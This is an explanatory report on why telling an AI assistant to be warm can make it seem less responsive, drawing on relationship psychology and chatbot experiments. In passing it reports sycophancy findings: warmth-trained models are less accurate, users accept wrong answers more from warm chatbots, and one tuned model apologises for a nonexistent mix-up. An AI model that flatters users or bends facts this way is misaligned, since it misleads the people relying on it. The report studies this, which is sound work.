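# Why telling an AI assistant to be warm can make it seem less responsive

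## Warmth and responsiveness, and how an assistant is made warm

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to plausibly continue whatever text it receives. Companies that build products on these models usually write a persona that describes how the assistant should behave with every user, and very often they ask it to be warm, meaning caring, friendly and encouraging. They expect users to feel better understood, and in several experiments users do. In other cases, users of the warmer version feel less understood, or judge it less adaptive or less helpful than the version without the instruction to be warm.

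Two bodies of research help explain why an assistant told to be warm can seem less responsive. The first, on responsiveness, comes from the psychology of close relationships. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, traced it to a model of intimacy that he and Phil Shaver published in 1988. The second, communication accommodation theory, describes how speakers adjust to one another. It comes from the sociolinguistics of Howard Giles and colleagues, and chatbot studies such as *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) now cite their work.

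In an invented example, a user writes: "My dad had a biopsy two weeks ago. The clinic promised results by Friday, it's Tuesday, and all they tell me is that it's pending. What do I say when I call?"

One assistant replies: "Ask whether the lab still has the sample or whether the report is back and waiting for the doctor, because 'pending' can mean either. Then ask who will phone you and on what day. Have your dad beside you when you call, since the clinic may need his permission to talk to you."

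Another replies: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Waiting is so hard, and your dad is lucky to have someone who cares this much. When you call, just be honest about how you feel and ask for an update. Be gentle with yourself. I'm here for you every step of the way!"

The second reply sounds warmer, but the plain reply is more contingent, meaning that it depends more on what this person has just said. If the message had been about a sister waiting to hear from a bank about her mortgage, the warm reply would only need "sister" in place of "dad", while the plain reply would be useless.

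### Warmth, relational behaviour and responsiveness

Warmth describes the manner of a reply. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) defined a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They took the idea from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that treats warmth, the judgement of whether others mean to help or harm, as a basic dimension of how people see each other. Their automatic measure compares how probable a reply's text is after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". Because the calculation uses only the reply, a reply can score high on warmth whatever the user wrote. A comparable measure of responsiveness would also have to include the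 user's message.

Relational behaviour is anything a speaker does to build or maintain a relationship beyond doing the task, and these acts can convey a warm manner. In the clinic example, they are an expression of sympathy, praise for the user as a son or daughter, and a promise of company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls relationship-seeking AI and gives a longer list: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signals of investment in the user. These acts don't always seem warm, since a reader may find a compliment false, and a brief, courteous answer may seem warm without any of them.

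A reply is responsive when it fits the person it is written to, and a responsive reply can also be warm. For example, "Four days past the date they promised is a long time to wait on a biopsy" is both sympathetic and specific to the user's situation.

Researchers mostly measure perceived responsiveness, a person's sense that a partner understands, validates and cares for them. The review *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) describes a sequence in which one person discloses something, the other responds, and the discloser judges how far the response showed understanding, validation and caring. Understanding means that the partner has grasped the facts, needs and goals that matter to the person. For the user with the biopsy, that includes seeing that the clinic's one-word answer is the obstacle. Validation means that the partner respects the person's view, for instance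 by treating another call as reasonable rather than a nuisance. Caring means that the partner is concerned for the person's welfare and ready to act on that concern.

This definition includes warmth only as part of caring. In *Lightening the Load*, Visserman (2021) listed expressing warmth and affection under caring, along with concern for the other person's well-being and willingness to attend to their needs. A warm manner therefore directly supplies part of one component. Any effect on understanding or validation must come through what the reply contains, or through a good general impression that influences the other judgements.

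The concept of responsiveness was developed for couples and friends, but it also applies outside close relationships. Reis reported a survey of 819 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in which patients who saw their physician as responsive also reported better health, even after the researchers adjusted for general satisfaction with care. Whether the concept carries over to software is open to doubt. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) concludes that chatbots can respond in ways that people perceive as supportive, but cannot supply everything a close relationship does.

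Researchers measure responsiveness with questionnaires. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real interpersonal conflict with a chatbot, then rate from 1 to 7 how much it had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Reis's questionnaire for human partners has items such as "My partner is aware of what I am thinking and feeling" and "My partner expresses liking and encouragement for me".

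The wording of the items affects how a result about warmth should be interpreted. Of the six chatbot items, "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" all concern approval, so a reply that simply took the user's side could score well on them. Reis's item on liking and encouragement comes close to measuring relational behaviour. Users also tend not to separate the parts of responsiveness. Kirk and colleagues asked users whether they felt connected to the AI, whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings, and whether it really understood them. The answers correlated so strongly (between 0.73 and 0.79) that the researchers pooled them into one score. A pooled score can rise because users feel more cared for, even if their sense of being understood stays the same or drops.

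### Three ways to make a model warm

The easiest way to make an assistant warm is a system prompt, a text that the developer places before the user's first message and that the model processes along with the conversation. It doesn't change the model itself. The very short prompt in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reads "You are a warm, friendly assistant" and adds that the assistant uses emojis and human-like language. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, which publishes instructions for the Claude apps, includes the sentence "Claude uses a warm tone" in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, followed by instructions to treat users with kindness and to push back constructively. Other prompts run to a dozen lines, such as the one in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which tells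 the model to write as if it were the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Some of its instructions depend on the user, such as expressing empathy specific to the person's situation. Others, such as using a familiar tone that suggests ongoing rapport, apply to everyone, even a stranger asking a first question. The developer writes any system prompt before the user has typed anything, so it can direct the model to attend to the user but cannot contain anything about them. Relational behaviour that comes from such a prompt is instructed warmth, the main subject here.

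A second method, fine-tuning, changes a finished model by training it further on a chosen set of examples. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while preserving its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Measured warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data, then levelled off. A model trained this way is warm without being instructed to be, sometimes where nothing calls for it. When one of the five, a Mistral model, was asked a trivia question about who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, it began by apologising for "the mix-up earlier" and thanking the user for pointing it out, although the question mentioned no mix-up.

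Steering changes a model's activations as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. Kirk and colleagues looked for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply, and used them to train a vector *v* for one layer of Llama-3.1-70B. Adding *v* makes the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the other less probable, and subtracting it does the reverse. The activations *h* become *h* + λ*v*, where λ controls how much of *v* is added or subtracted. In the experiments with users, λ ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At zero, the model behaved as it normally does.

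The steering dial, λ, gives finer control over dose, meaning how far relational behaviour is increased from a stated starting point. One step of λ raised an automatic relationship-seeking score, on a scale from 1 to 10, by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users asked in mid-conversation for the opposite style, for example that the assistant "act more like a tool", prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25. This stability is useful in an experiment, but it is a drawback for users who want a different manner, because they can change a prompted persona more easily.

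### What an instruction adds to

The default model, which is the same model without the added warmth instruction, is rarely cold, because developers have already trained it to converse agreeably. Yazan and colleagues gave their neutral chatbot no style instruction because GPT-4.1 seemed to them fairly neutral on factual questions. Participants still rated its warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint, compared with 5.66 for the version with the warmth instruction. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on the ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28 on their dial, already some way towards the warm end.

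An instruction to be warm adds to the warmth a model already shows. A model that would have opened with "That sounds stressful" anyway has to do something more to comply, and the easiest thing to add is more relational behaviour. For the same reason, experiments that compare a "warm" assistant with a "neutral" one are usually comparing two levels of warmth.

How much warmth the default contributes varies. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, published by PsyPost, describes an experiment in which an empathetic chatbot gave people a greater sense of belonging, while the default chatbot did about as well as one made deliberately factual and non-relational. In that study, the default left plenty of room for added warmth to help. A developer therefore needs to consider the particular model and task before adding warmth, and to check which default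 applies. Anthropic's published prompt, for example, applies to its own apps but not to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude.

### Three claims in one complaint

"We told it to be warm and it became less responsive" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The claim that telling an assistant to be warm makes it seem less responsive can mean that users rate the warm version lower for responsiveness than other users rate the default model. A randomised experiment with a questionnaire can establish this difference but not its cause. The replies might have fitted the users' messages equally well in both conditions.

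The claim that a warm assistant is less responsive can be about the replies themselves, meaning that they depend less on what the user wrote. Users' feelings can't settle this, but a researcher could test it by sending the model two different messages and seeing how much of the reply changes, or by asking judges to match replies to the messages that drew them. To keep style constant, Yazan and colleagues made every warm answer open with "Amazing question!", whatever the question, and close with an offer to explore the topic further. The same problem arises whenever a style is fixed in advance, as in *Mind the Style* (2026), which used accommodation theory to study a chatbot that kept one communication style throughout. Accommodation means adjusting to the other speaker, which a fixed style does not do, however friendly it is.

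Lower contingency doesn't always lead to lower ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that, among participants whose assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, relationship-seeking versions still seemed more personalised, by 13.2 points out of 100, so warmth had made the assistant seem more tailored to the person than it was.

Finally, the claim can mean that the warm version responds as well as the default but less well than its manner led the user to expect. Reis noted that people judge responsiveness against their expectations, so the same act can seem more responsive from a casual acquaintance than from a close friend. A prompt that makes an assistant sound like the user's closest friend encourages the user to judge it by the higher standard. "Ask them for an update" is passable advice from a stranger at a help desk, but thin from someone who has just promised to be there every step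 of the way.

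## Experiments that made an assistant warmer or more adaptive

A direct test of whether telling an assistant to be warm makes it seem less responsive would randomly assign people to the default model or the warm version and compare their ratings of its responsiveness. None of the experiments below found lower ratings for the warm version in such a comparison, so the evidence for this effect is indirect. The experiment with the closest design found that people preferred the warm version on almost every measure. The signs of a drawback come from experiments that measured something else, such as usefulness or persuasion, or that changed something other than warmth.

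### Warm chatbots that people preferred

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports two experiments and has the design closest to this report's question. In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy had an eight-minute text chat, on any topic they liked, with one of three versions of a chatbot. One version had background instructions to be relational, meaning warm, empathetic and human-like. Another had instructions to be factual and task-oriented and to avoid emotional language, and the third ran on its default settings. People who talked to the relational version rated it as more human-like and more empathetic than the other groups rated theirs, and they felt closer to it.

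Perceived empathy is close to perceived responsiveness, though not identical, because someone who calls a chatbot empathetic usually means that it understood their feelings and cared about them. The result therefore counts against any general rule that telling a model to be warm makes it seem less responsive. But the conditions favoured the warm chatbot. The default chatbot in this study did only about as well as a deliberately factual one, and participants had no task to finish, so much of what they could judge was the chatbot's manner. PsyPost adds that most participants were young adults and that each had only one short conversation.

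The second experiment, with 158 people, measured perceived responsiveness itself but left out the default version. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or more personal ones, taken from the Fast Friends procedure, an exercise psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. The relational style again produced more closeness than the factual style. The personal questions increased closeness indirectly. People disclosed more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. Researchers describe the same sequence of disclosure, response and judgement in couples. The experiment doesn't prove that each step causes the next, because Telari and colleagues randomised the style and the questions but not how much people disclosed or how responsive they found the chatbot.

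A friendly manner also did well in a task with a right answer. In *Mind the Style*, 312 people in the United States had eight minutes to find their country's embassy on a city map with help from NAVI, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. One version of NAVI was warm, polite and encouraging, while the other gave short replies without social niceties. Both revealed the same route in the same order. Participants then rated the conversation on a 19-item questionnaire, with items such as "The conversation flowed smoothly". The friendly version averaged about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, and the direct version about 96. The difference was 0.36 times the typical spread of individual scores (Cohen's *d*), which falls between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The right building was picked by 76% of people who used the friendly version and 62% of those who used the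 direct one.

Friendliness may not explain all of the friendly NAVI's advantage. It also repeated its instructions when a participant seemed confused, and the description of the direct NAVI doesn't mention such help. Repeating a direction to someone who seems lost is a contingent reply, so some of the advantage could have come from better-fitting help. The two groups gave similar answers when asked separately whether NAVI had helped them solve the task effectively. Another 158 people, who got step-by-step written instructions and no chatbot, found the embassy most often. The experiment shows that friendly is better than curt, but no group used GPT-4.1 without a style instruction, so it doesn't show whether added friendliness is better than the default.

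Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of a warm manner separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, with an average age of 21, hold 18 short interactions each with Gemini 2.0, or more than 2,000 in total. Prompts set two of the chatbot's qualities to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For about half the participants, the qualities were warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence). For the rest, they were cognitive empathy (working out another person's state of mind) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Each participant tried all nine combinations of levels and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after each one.

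Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.02 points, trust by 0.54 and usefulness by 0.67. Raising it further to maximal made no reliable difference to human-likeness or trust. Usefulness ratings were 0.53 points higher at maximal warmth than at minimal, a slightly smaller gain than at medium warmth. Competence had a much larger effect on usefulness ratings, which were 2.56 points higher for a moderately competent chatbot than for a minimally competent one.

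Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium made the chatbot seem more useful, by 0.75 points, and more trustworthy, by 0.53. Raising affective empathy made it seem more human-like, by 0.46 points, but had no detectable effect on usefulness or trust. Of the components of responsiveness, cognitive empathy is closest to understanding, while affective empathy is closer to relational behaviour such as saying "I'm so sorry you're going through this". A prompt that asks mainly for expressions of feeling might therefore make a chatbot seem more human but not more useful.

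That inference needs some caution, because Kadambi and colleagues assigned each participant one of four topics, and two of these were biology and nineteenth-century American history, where shared feeling matters little. They report stronger effects on personal topics such as relationship advice, although no difference between individual topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In their lowest setting, the chatbot was also instructed to show minimal warmth, which made it colder than most default models. The large gains between minimal and medium warmth may therefore mostly reflect the harm done by making a model cold. A developer who adds warmth to a friendly default is probably starting higher on the scale, where the gains were small.

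### Adding warmth to a model that already seems friendly

Telling a model to be warm reliably makes it seem warmer. In Yazan and colleagues' information-search experiment, the instruction raised the warmth rating of an already fairly warm chatbot by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The instruction can work without changing the reply. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots that showed users some of their "thinking". When that thinking was emotionally supportive, users rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71, compared with 4.01 for one that showed no thinking. Competence ratings didn't reliably change.

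Other effects are less consistent. In the information-search experiment, 199 people received six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and the researchers deliberately made half the answers wrong. They had the warm chatbot restyle the neutral answers, so both groups' answers started from the same information. When the answer was wrong, the odds that a participant accepted it were about twice as high in the warm group. The odds rose by a similar amount when the answer was right, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

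These participants didn't rate how well the chatbot had understood them, and a question about plant biodiversity gives it little to understand. But in this experiment, adding warmth to a chatbot that people already found fairly warm didn't lead them to discount what it told them. If anything, they went along with it more, which can help or harm them depending on whether the answer is right.

The same three researchers got a different result when the chatbot had to argue a case. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people in the United Kingdom an invented scenario in which a city plans a new flood barrier and experts recommend setting aside a budget for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which drew on the same arguments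 for everyone to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version opened each answer with one of three stock greetings that praised the question, and added emojis. A tailored version named the participant's work, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. A third version was both warm and tailored, and a fourth was neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the average drop in confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller. The assistant that was both warm and tailored did roughly as well as the plain one, and the 3.6-point gap between them could easily be chance. Neither feature changed how much people trusted the assistant. Decisions also barely differed between versions, with 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejecting it.

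Persuasiveness differs from responsiveness, and a less persuasive assistant did these users no harm because the scenario had no correct answer. The result is still relevant because the warmth was again stock praise, unrelated to what the user asked. On its own, the praise made the assistant seem warmer but less persuasive. When the rest of the answer was tailored to the user, the praise did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit the style of a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. They also found that tailoring made the neutral assistant seem warmer, so an assistant can gain some warmth just by addressing the person's situation.

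The researchers did not test that explanation, and a simpler one is possible. Both features changed the length and readability of the answers. When the researchers controlled for these differences, the separate penalties for warmth and for tailoring were no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of combining them remained.

Of these experiments, a six-week trial of a fitness coach comes closest to showing a drawback of added warmth in ordinary use. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a coach on GPT-4o, which people used through WhatsApp every two days. One version was instructed not to be empathetic. The standard version was instructed to be empathetic in its first session and then relied on the model's own empathy, so it was close to a default model but a little warmer. The third version had an added empathy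 component. A classifier searched each user message for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and the system then chose a type of response according to how often health professionals had used it in similar cases. This coach's empathy was therefore contingent on what the user had just written.

Each participant used all three versions, switching every week. On average, they rated the non-empathetic coach's recommendations most useful (4.06 out of 5), followed by the standard coach's (3.96) and the empathetic coach's (3.87). The empathetic coach also scored lowest for relieving stress, which is surprising because it attended most closely to bad feelings. It scored highest on average for sincerity, reliability and empathy. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial began with 33 people, but the analysis covers only 13, mainly because 16 dropped out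 before trying every version. With so few participants, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

People's intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, did improve faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. The difference was about a hundredth of a point per day, which would add up to nearly half a point over six weeks. Yet participants often struggled to tell the versions apart. In a short pilot with 21 other people, some had described even the non-empathetic coach as friendly. Users may hardly notice when a developer adds empathy to a capable default.

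Li and colleagues also asked 106 people who applied to join the trial what kind of coach they wanted. Opinions on empathy varied but leaned towards a more direct coach. Applicants agreed much more about personalised advice, and most wanted more of it. Overall, they cared more about getting advice suited to them than about the assistant expressing concern. They were looking for help with exercise, so their answers may not carry over to someone who wants to talk about a bereavement.

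### Matching the user's style

An assistant can also copy some of the user's writing style. People in conversation tend to converge in their use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which carry grammar more than content. Researchers call this language style matching, and it tends to accompany rapport. A chatbot that did the same might seem more attentive.

*The Adaptation Paradox* tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analysis were published in advance. In it, 162 people in the United States chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1-nano. In the static version, a single prompt told the model to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" throughout. In the adaptive version, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages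 and used the result to write a new style instruction. For a user who seemed informal and sociable, the instruction might be to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Nobody told the participants which version they had.

Participants rated the adaptive version as less adaptive than the static one. They gave the adaptive version 3.74 out of 5 and the static version 4.14 on whether the chatbot's language style "seemed to adapt to the way I was talking" (*d* = 0.48). They were also less satisfied with the adaptive version (*d* = 0.35) and found it less personalised and less human-like. Ratings of rapport, trust, engagement and social presence didn't differ reliably.

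The researchers attribute this to an unstable persona. A chatbot that rewrites its style instruction before every reply may sound casual in one message and formal in the next. Users can't see that it is adapting to their own writing, so the changes seem inconsistent rather than attentive. The researchers compare this to over-accommodation, when a speaker adjusts more than the listener wants.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. The researchers developed it from exploratory analyses of the chat logs, and they never varied how abruptly the style could change. In those logs, the two versions matched users' style equally well when averaged over the conversation, but matching declined from turn to turn in the static version and held steadier in the adaptive one. Participants may therefore have had very little extra adaptation to notice, while still experiencing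 any side effects of the changing instructions.

Mirroring someone's style differs from adding warmth, because a chatbot that mirrors a curt user becomes curt, while a warm persona stays warm with everyone. The experiment didn't compare more warmth with less, and the version with a fixed instruction to be friendly got better ratings. Taken by itself, that result favours giving an assistant a steady, friendly manner.

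The experiment does establish that how much users feel a chatbot adapts to them can vary independently of how much it actually adapts. The static chatbot made no deliberate adjustment to anyone's style, yet people still tended to agree that it had adapted to theirs. Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap in their steering trials, where warmth made an assistant seem more personalised than it was. A developer therefore can't assume that users will notice when an assistant is made more responsive, or that a high rating means its replies fit the user.

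Similarity to the user can also help. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments with 100 people each, using language models prompted to write like someone with a particular psychology. The first varied anxious symptoms and the second varied extroversion. In the third, which was preregistered, the model either exactly mirrored the participant's personality or took on its inverse. People felt more affiliation with models that shared their traits, even though they knew they were talking to an artificial system.

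This fits the idea of an unstable persona, because a mirrored personality can stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas Kagami's style instruction could change with each reply. The two projects also copied different features. A user may recognise a fellow introvert but is unlikely to notice that an assistant uses prepositions at the same rate they do. An experiment could test whether stability explains the different results by copying the same features once at the start for some users and continuously for others.

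### The experiments side by side

| Study | Manipulation | Comparison | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telari and colleagues, Study 1 (N = 163) | Prompt for a warm, empathetic, human-like style | Default and factual versions | Higher perceived empathy, human-likeness and closeness | Benefit |
| Telari and colleagues, Study 2 (N = 158) | The same style, with small-talk or personal questions | Factual version only | More closeness; personal questions raised perceived responsiveness through disclosure | Benefit |
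| *Mind the Style* (N = 470, including 158 without a chatbot) | Friendly, encouraging prompt | Direct, task-focused prompt | Satisfaction *d* = 0.36; task success 76% against 62% | Benefit over a curt version; written instructions did best |
| Kadambi and colleagues (N = 115) | Three levels of warmth and competence, or of two kinds of empathy | Minimal level | Warmth raised human-likeness, trust and usefulness; affective empathy left trust and usefulness unchanged | Benefit, mostly between minimal and medium |
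| *Watching AI Think* | Emotionally supportive visible "thinking" | No visible thinking | Warmth 4.71 against 4.01; no reliable change in competence | Benefit for warmth only |
| Yazan and colleagues, information search (N = 199) | Warm, friendly prompt with emojis | Same model without a style instruction | Warmth 5.66 against 4.78; more agreement with wrong answers | Mixed |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget (N = 407) | Stock praise and emojis, with or without tailoring | Plain assistant | Warmth alone cut persuasion by about 7 points; no reliable loss when combined with tailoring | Cost for persuasion |
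| Li and colleagues (N = 13) | Added component for empathy | Standard and non-empathetic coaches | Slightly lower usefulness and higher sincerity, neither reliable; faster growth in intention to follow advice | Unclear |
| *The Adaptation Paradox* (N = 162) | Style matching, renewed at every turn | Fixed friendly style | Less perceived adaptation (*d* = 0.48) and less satisfaction (*d* = 0.35) | Cost, from style matching and not from warmth |
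| Castiello and colleagues (three experiments, n = 100 each) | Prompts to show particular psychological traits | Opposite traits | More affiliation when the model shared the user's traits | Benefit, from similarity and not from warmth |

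## How people judge that they have been understood

People's ratings of how well a chatbot adapts can differ from what it actually does, as they did with Kagami. Explaining these ratings requires an account of how people judge a partner's reply. Reis and Shaver's intimacy process model, which describes how closeness grows through many small exchanges, is one such account.

### From one disclosure to the next

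*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) describes a sequence of disclosure, response and judgement. The speaker can disclose a fact, a thought or a feeling, and the listener may respond with sympathy, a question or a story of their own. The speaker's judgement of that response affects what they say next. Someone who feels understood may say more, while someone who doesn't may repeat themselves, correct the listener or change the subject. Over many exchanges, people form a general impression of how close the relationship is.

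In the invented clinic example, if the assistant explains what "pending" can mean, the user might then mention that the receptionist won't put them through to the doctor. If it only replies that waiting is hard, the user may have to ask again.

Reis and Shaver thought that intimacy depended more on how the speaker interpreted the listener's response than on the disclosure or the response itself. A listener can make a sincere effort that the speaker doesn't find responsive, and the speaker's mood, self-esteem and expectations affect that judgment.

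What the listener does still matters. For *Responsive behaviors in good times and in bad* (2008), Maisel, Gable and Strachman first asked 88 students what a supportive partner would do in a series of short stories, and collected 1,654 answers. They used these answers and the theory to write a coding guide, then filmed 79 dating couples telling each other about good and bad events. Questions and summaries counted as signs of understanding, and taking the partner's side counted as a sign of validation. People whose partners showed more of the listed behaviours felt their partners had been more responsive. The researchers treat understanding as the first step, because a listener probably needs to get the facts right before they can validate someone's reaction to them. For example, telling a frightened person "Of course you're furious" doesn't validate their fear.

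Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries. In their first study, 69 students filled in a form after every interaction of ten minutes or more for a week, and the analysis covered 1,494 conversations between two people. In the second, 89 students did so for two weeks, and the analysis covered 3,955 such conversations. Participants in the second study rated how understood, accepted and cared for they had felt, and how close they had felt to the other person. They felt closer in conversations where the partner seemed more responsive (the correlation within each person's diary averaged 0.59).

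People also felt closer to a partner when they had disclosed more, and perceived responsiveness accounted for only part of this link. Controlling for it lowered the coefficient for disclosure from 0.31 to 0.22. In the first study, which asked only about feeling accepted, the coefficient fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Diaries can't show what caused what, but people may come to feel closer to a partner partly because they have confided in them, even if the response was poor.

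The diaries also suggest that people can feel cared for without feeling understood. Ratings of feeling understood and feeling accepted were strongly correlated (0.81), but ratings of feeling cared for were less correlated with either (0.46 and 0.42, respectively).

### Why the amount of support is a poor guide

A speaker can't directly observe whether a listener has understood, so they have to judge from the response. Only the parts of the response that depend on what the speaker said are evidence of understanding. Ten sympathetic sentences that would suit any problem therefore show no more understanding than one. General sympathy can still be evidence of goodwill or effort, so this argument applies more to understanding than to caring.

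Research on couples suggests that more support isn't always better. People who believe that support is available tend to do well, but those who receive it often do no better, or do worse, than those who don't. *Invisible support and adjustment to stress* (Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler, 2000) compared support that recipients reported receiving with "invisible" support, which only the provider reported. Recipients were less depressed and anxious when the support was invisible. One explanation is that noticeable help can lower a person's self-esteem or draw their attention to the problem.

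In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) asked whether the effect of support depends on how responsive it is. Both members of 67 cohabiting couples filled in a questionnaire every night for two weeks. Anyone who had told their partner about a bad event that day rated, from 1 to 5, how much the partner had understood them, valued their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. The partner rated how much they had tried to do these things. Maisel and Gable compared the two reports to separate days when both partners reported support from days when only one did. The baseline was days when neither had shared a problem.

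People were sadder than at baseline on days when they reported receiving support, as Bolger and colleagues' results would predict, but this depended on how responsive the support was. On days when only the recipient reported support and rated it below average for responsiveness, sadness was 0.28 points above baseline and the sense of connection with the partner was 0.48 points below. When the recipient rated the support average or better, sadness was no higher than at baseline and connection was 0.17 points higher. Anxiety rose in both cases, but about half as much when the support was responsive.

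A sad person may judge their partner more harshly. Maisel and Gable adjusted for the previous day's mood and found that it didn't predict how responsive the partner seemed, but mood on the day itself could still have affected both ratings. The invisible-support days partly address this problem, because the partner rated the support and the recipient rated only their own feelings. When partners rated their own efforts low, recipients were 0.14 points sadder than at baseline and felt 0.23 points less connected. When partners rated their efforts high, neither measure changed reliably. However, these ratings reflect what partners were trying to do, and a partner can try hard and still misunderstand.

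*Perceived Partner Responsiveness Moderates the Association Between Received Emotional Support and All-Cause Mortality* (Selcuk and Ong, 2013) measured the amount of support separately from responsiveness. It used a national survey of 1,803 Americans who were married or living with a partner in 1995–96, of whom 102 had died by the end of 2004. Participants estimated how many hours of emotional support they received from their partner each month. They also rated, on a four-point scale, how much their partner cared about them, understood their feelings and appreciated them.

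The amount of support people received had no overall relationship with mortality. But among people who rated their partner's responsiveness below 1.91, each additional standard deviation of support was associated with at least 1.7 times the odds of dying during the study. Above that rating, the amount of support had no detectable relationship with mortality.

This finding needs a lot of caution. The average responsiveness rating was 3.53, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so very few participants can have scored below 1.91. Only 102 people in the whole sample died. The estimate for the lowest scorers depends heavily on a trend the researchers fitted to everyone. They adjusted for health at the start of the study, but people who later fell ill may have received more support because they were ill. The study is more useful for showing that hours of support and perceived responsiveness are different,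 since the correlation between them was only 0.28.

Some reasons human support can fail may not apply to software. A person might feel incapable or indebted when a partner steps in to help, but not when a chatbot does. A more likely problem for an assistant whose warmth was set in advance is that its support won't fit what the person needs.

### What a sympathetic phrase tells the user

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how an instruction to be warm can make a phrase less informative. Before reading a reply, a user thinks there is an even chance (0.5) that the assistant has grasped their problem. The default model writes "that sounds hard" in 60% of replies when it has grasped the problem and in 30% when it hasn't. In 200 replies, half of each kind, the phrase would appear 60 times with a grasp of the problem and 30 times without. When the user sees the phrase, the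 chance that the assistant has grasped the problem is therefore 60 out of 90, or 0.67. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.67

The developer then tells the model to be warm, and it writes "that sounds hard" in 98% of replies whether or not it has grasped the problem. The phrase is no longer evidence of understanding, so the chance that the model has grasped the problem stays at 0.5. A specific paraphrase is much better evidence, such as "So they promised Friday, and now they'll only tell you it's pending." If the model writes something that accurate in 70% of replies when it has grasped the problem and 10% when it hasn't, the paraphrase raises the chance to 0.875.

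| What the user reads | Frequency if the problem is grasped | Frequency if it isn't | Chance that it is grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds hard" from the default model | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| "That sounds hard" from the model told to be warm | 98% | 98% | 0.5 |
| A specific paraphrase | 70% | 10% | 0.875 |

How much the user learns from a reply depends on how many times more often the model gives it when it has grasped the problem than when it hasn't. This ratio is 2 for the default model's phrase, 1 for the warm model's and 7 for the paraphrase. The instruction to be warm also removes a useful warning. When the default model omits the phrase, the chance that it has grasped the problem falls to 0.36, so the user has a reason to check the answer. The warm model hardly ever omits the phrase, and does so equally often whether or not it has grasped the problem.

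A warm reply can still contain other evidence of understanding. If the warm model paraphrases as often and as accurately as before, a user who reads both the phrase and a paraphrase would put the chance that the model has grasped the problem at 87.5%. With the default model they would put it at 93%, assuming that the phrase and the paraphrase are independent given whether the model has grasped the problem. The loss is small when a reply contains something specific and larger when it offers only sympathy. It also shrinks as the assistant improves. A user who already thinks there is a 95% chance that the assistant has grasped the problem would only reach 97% after reading the default model's phrase, so they lose little if the phrase stops being informative.

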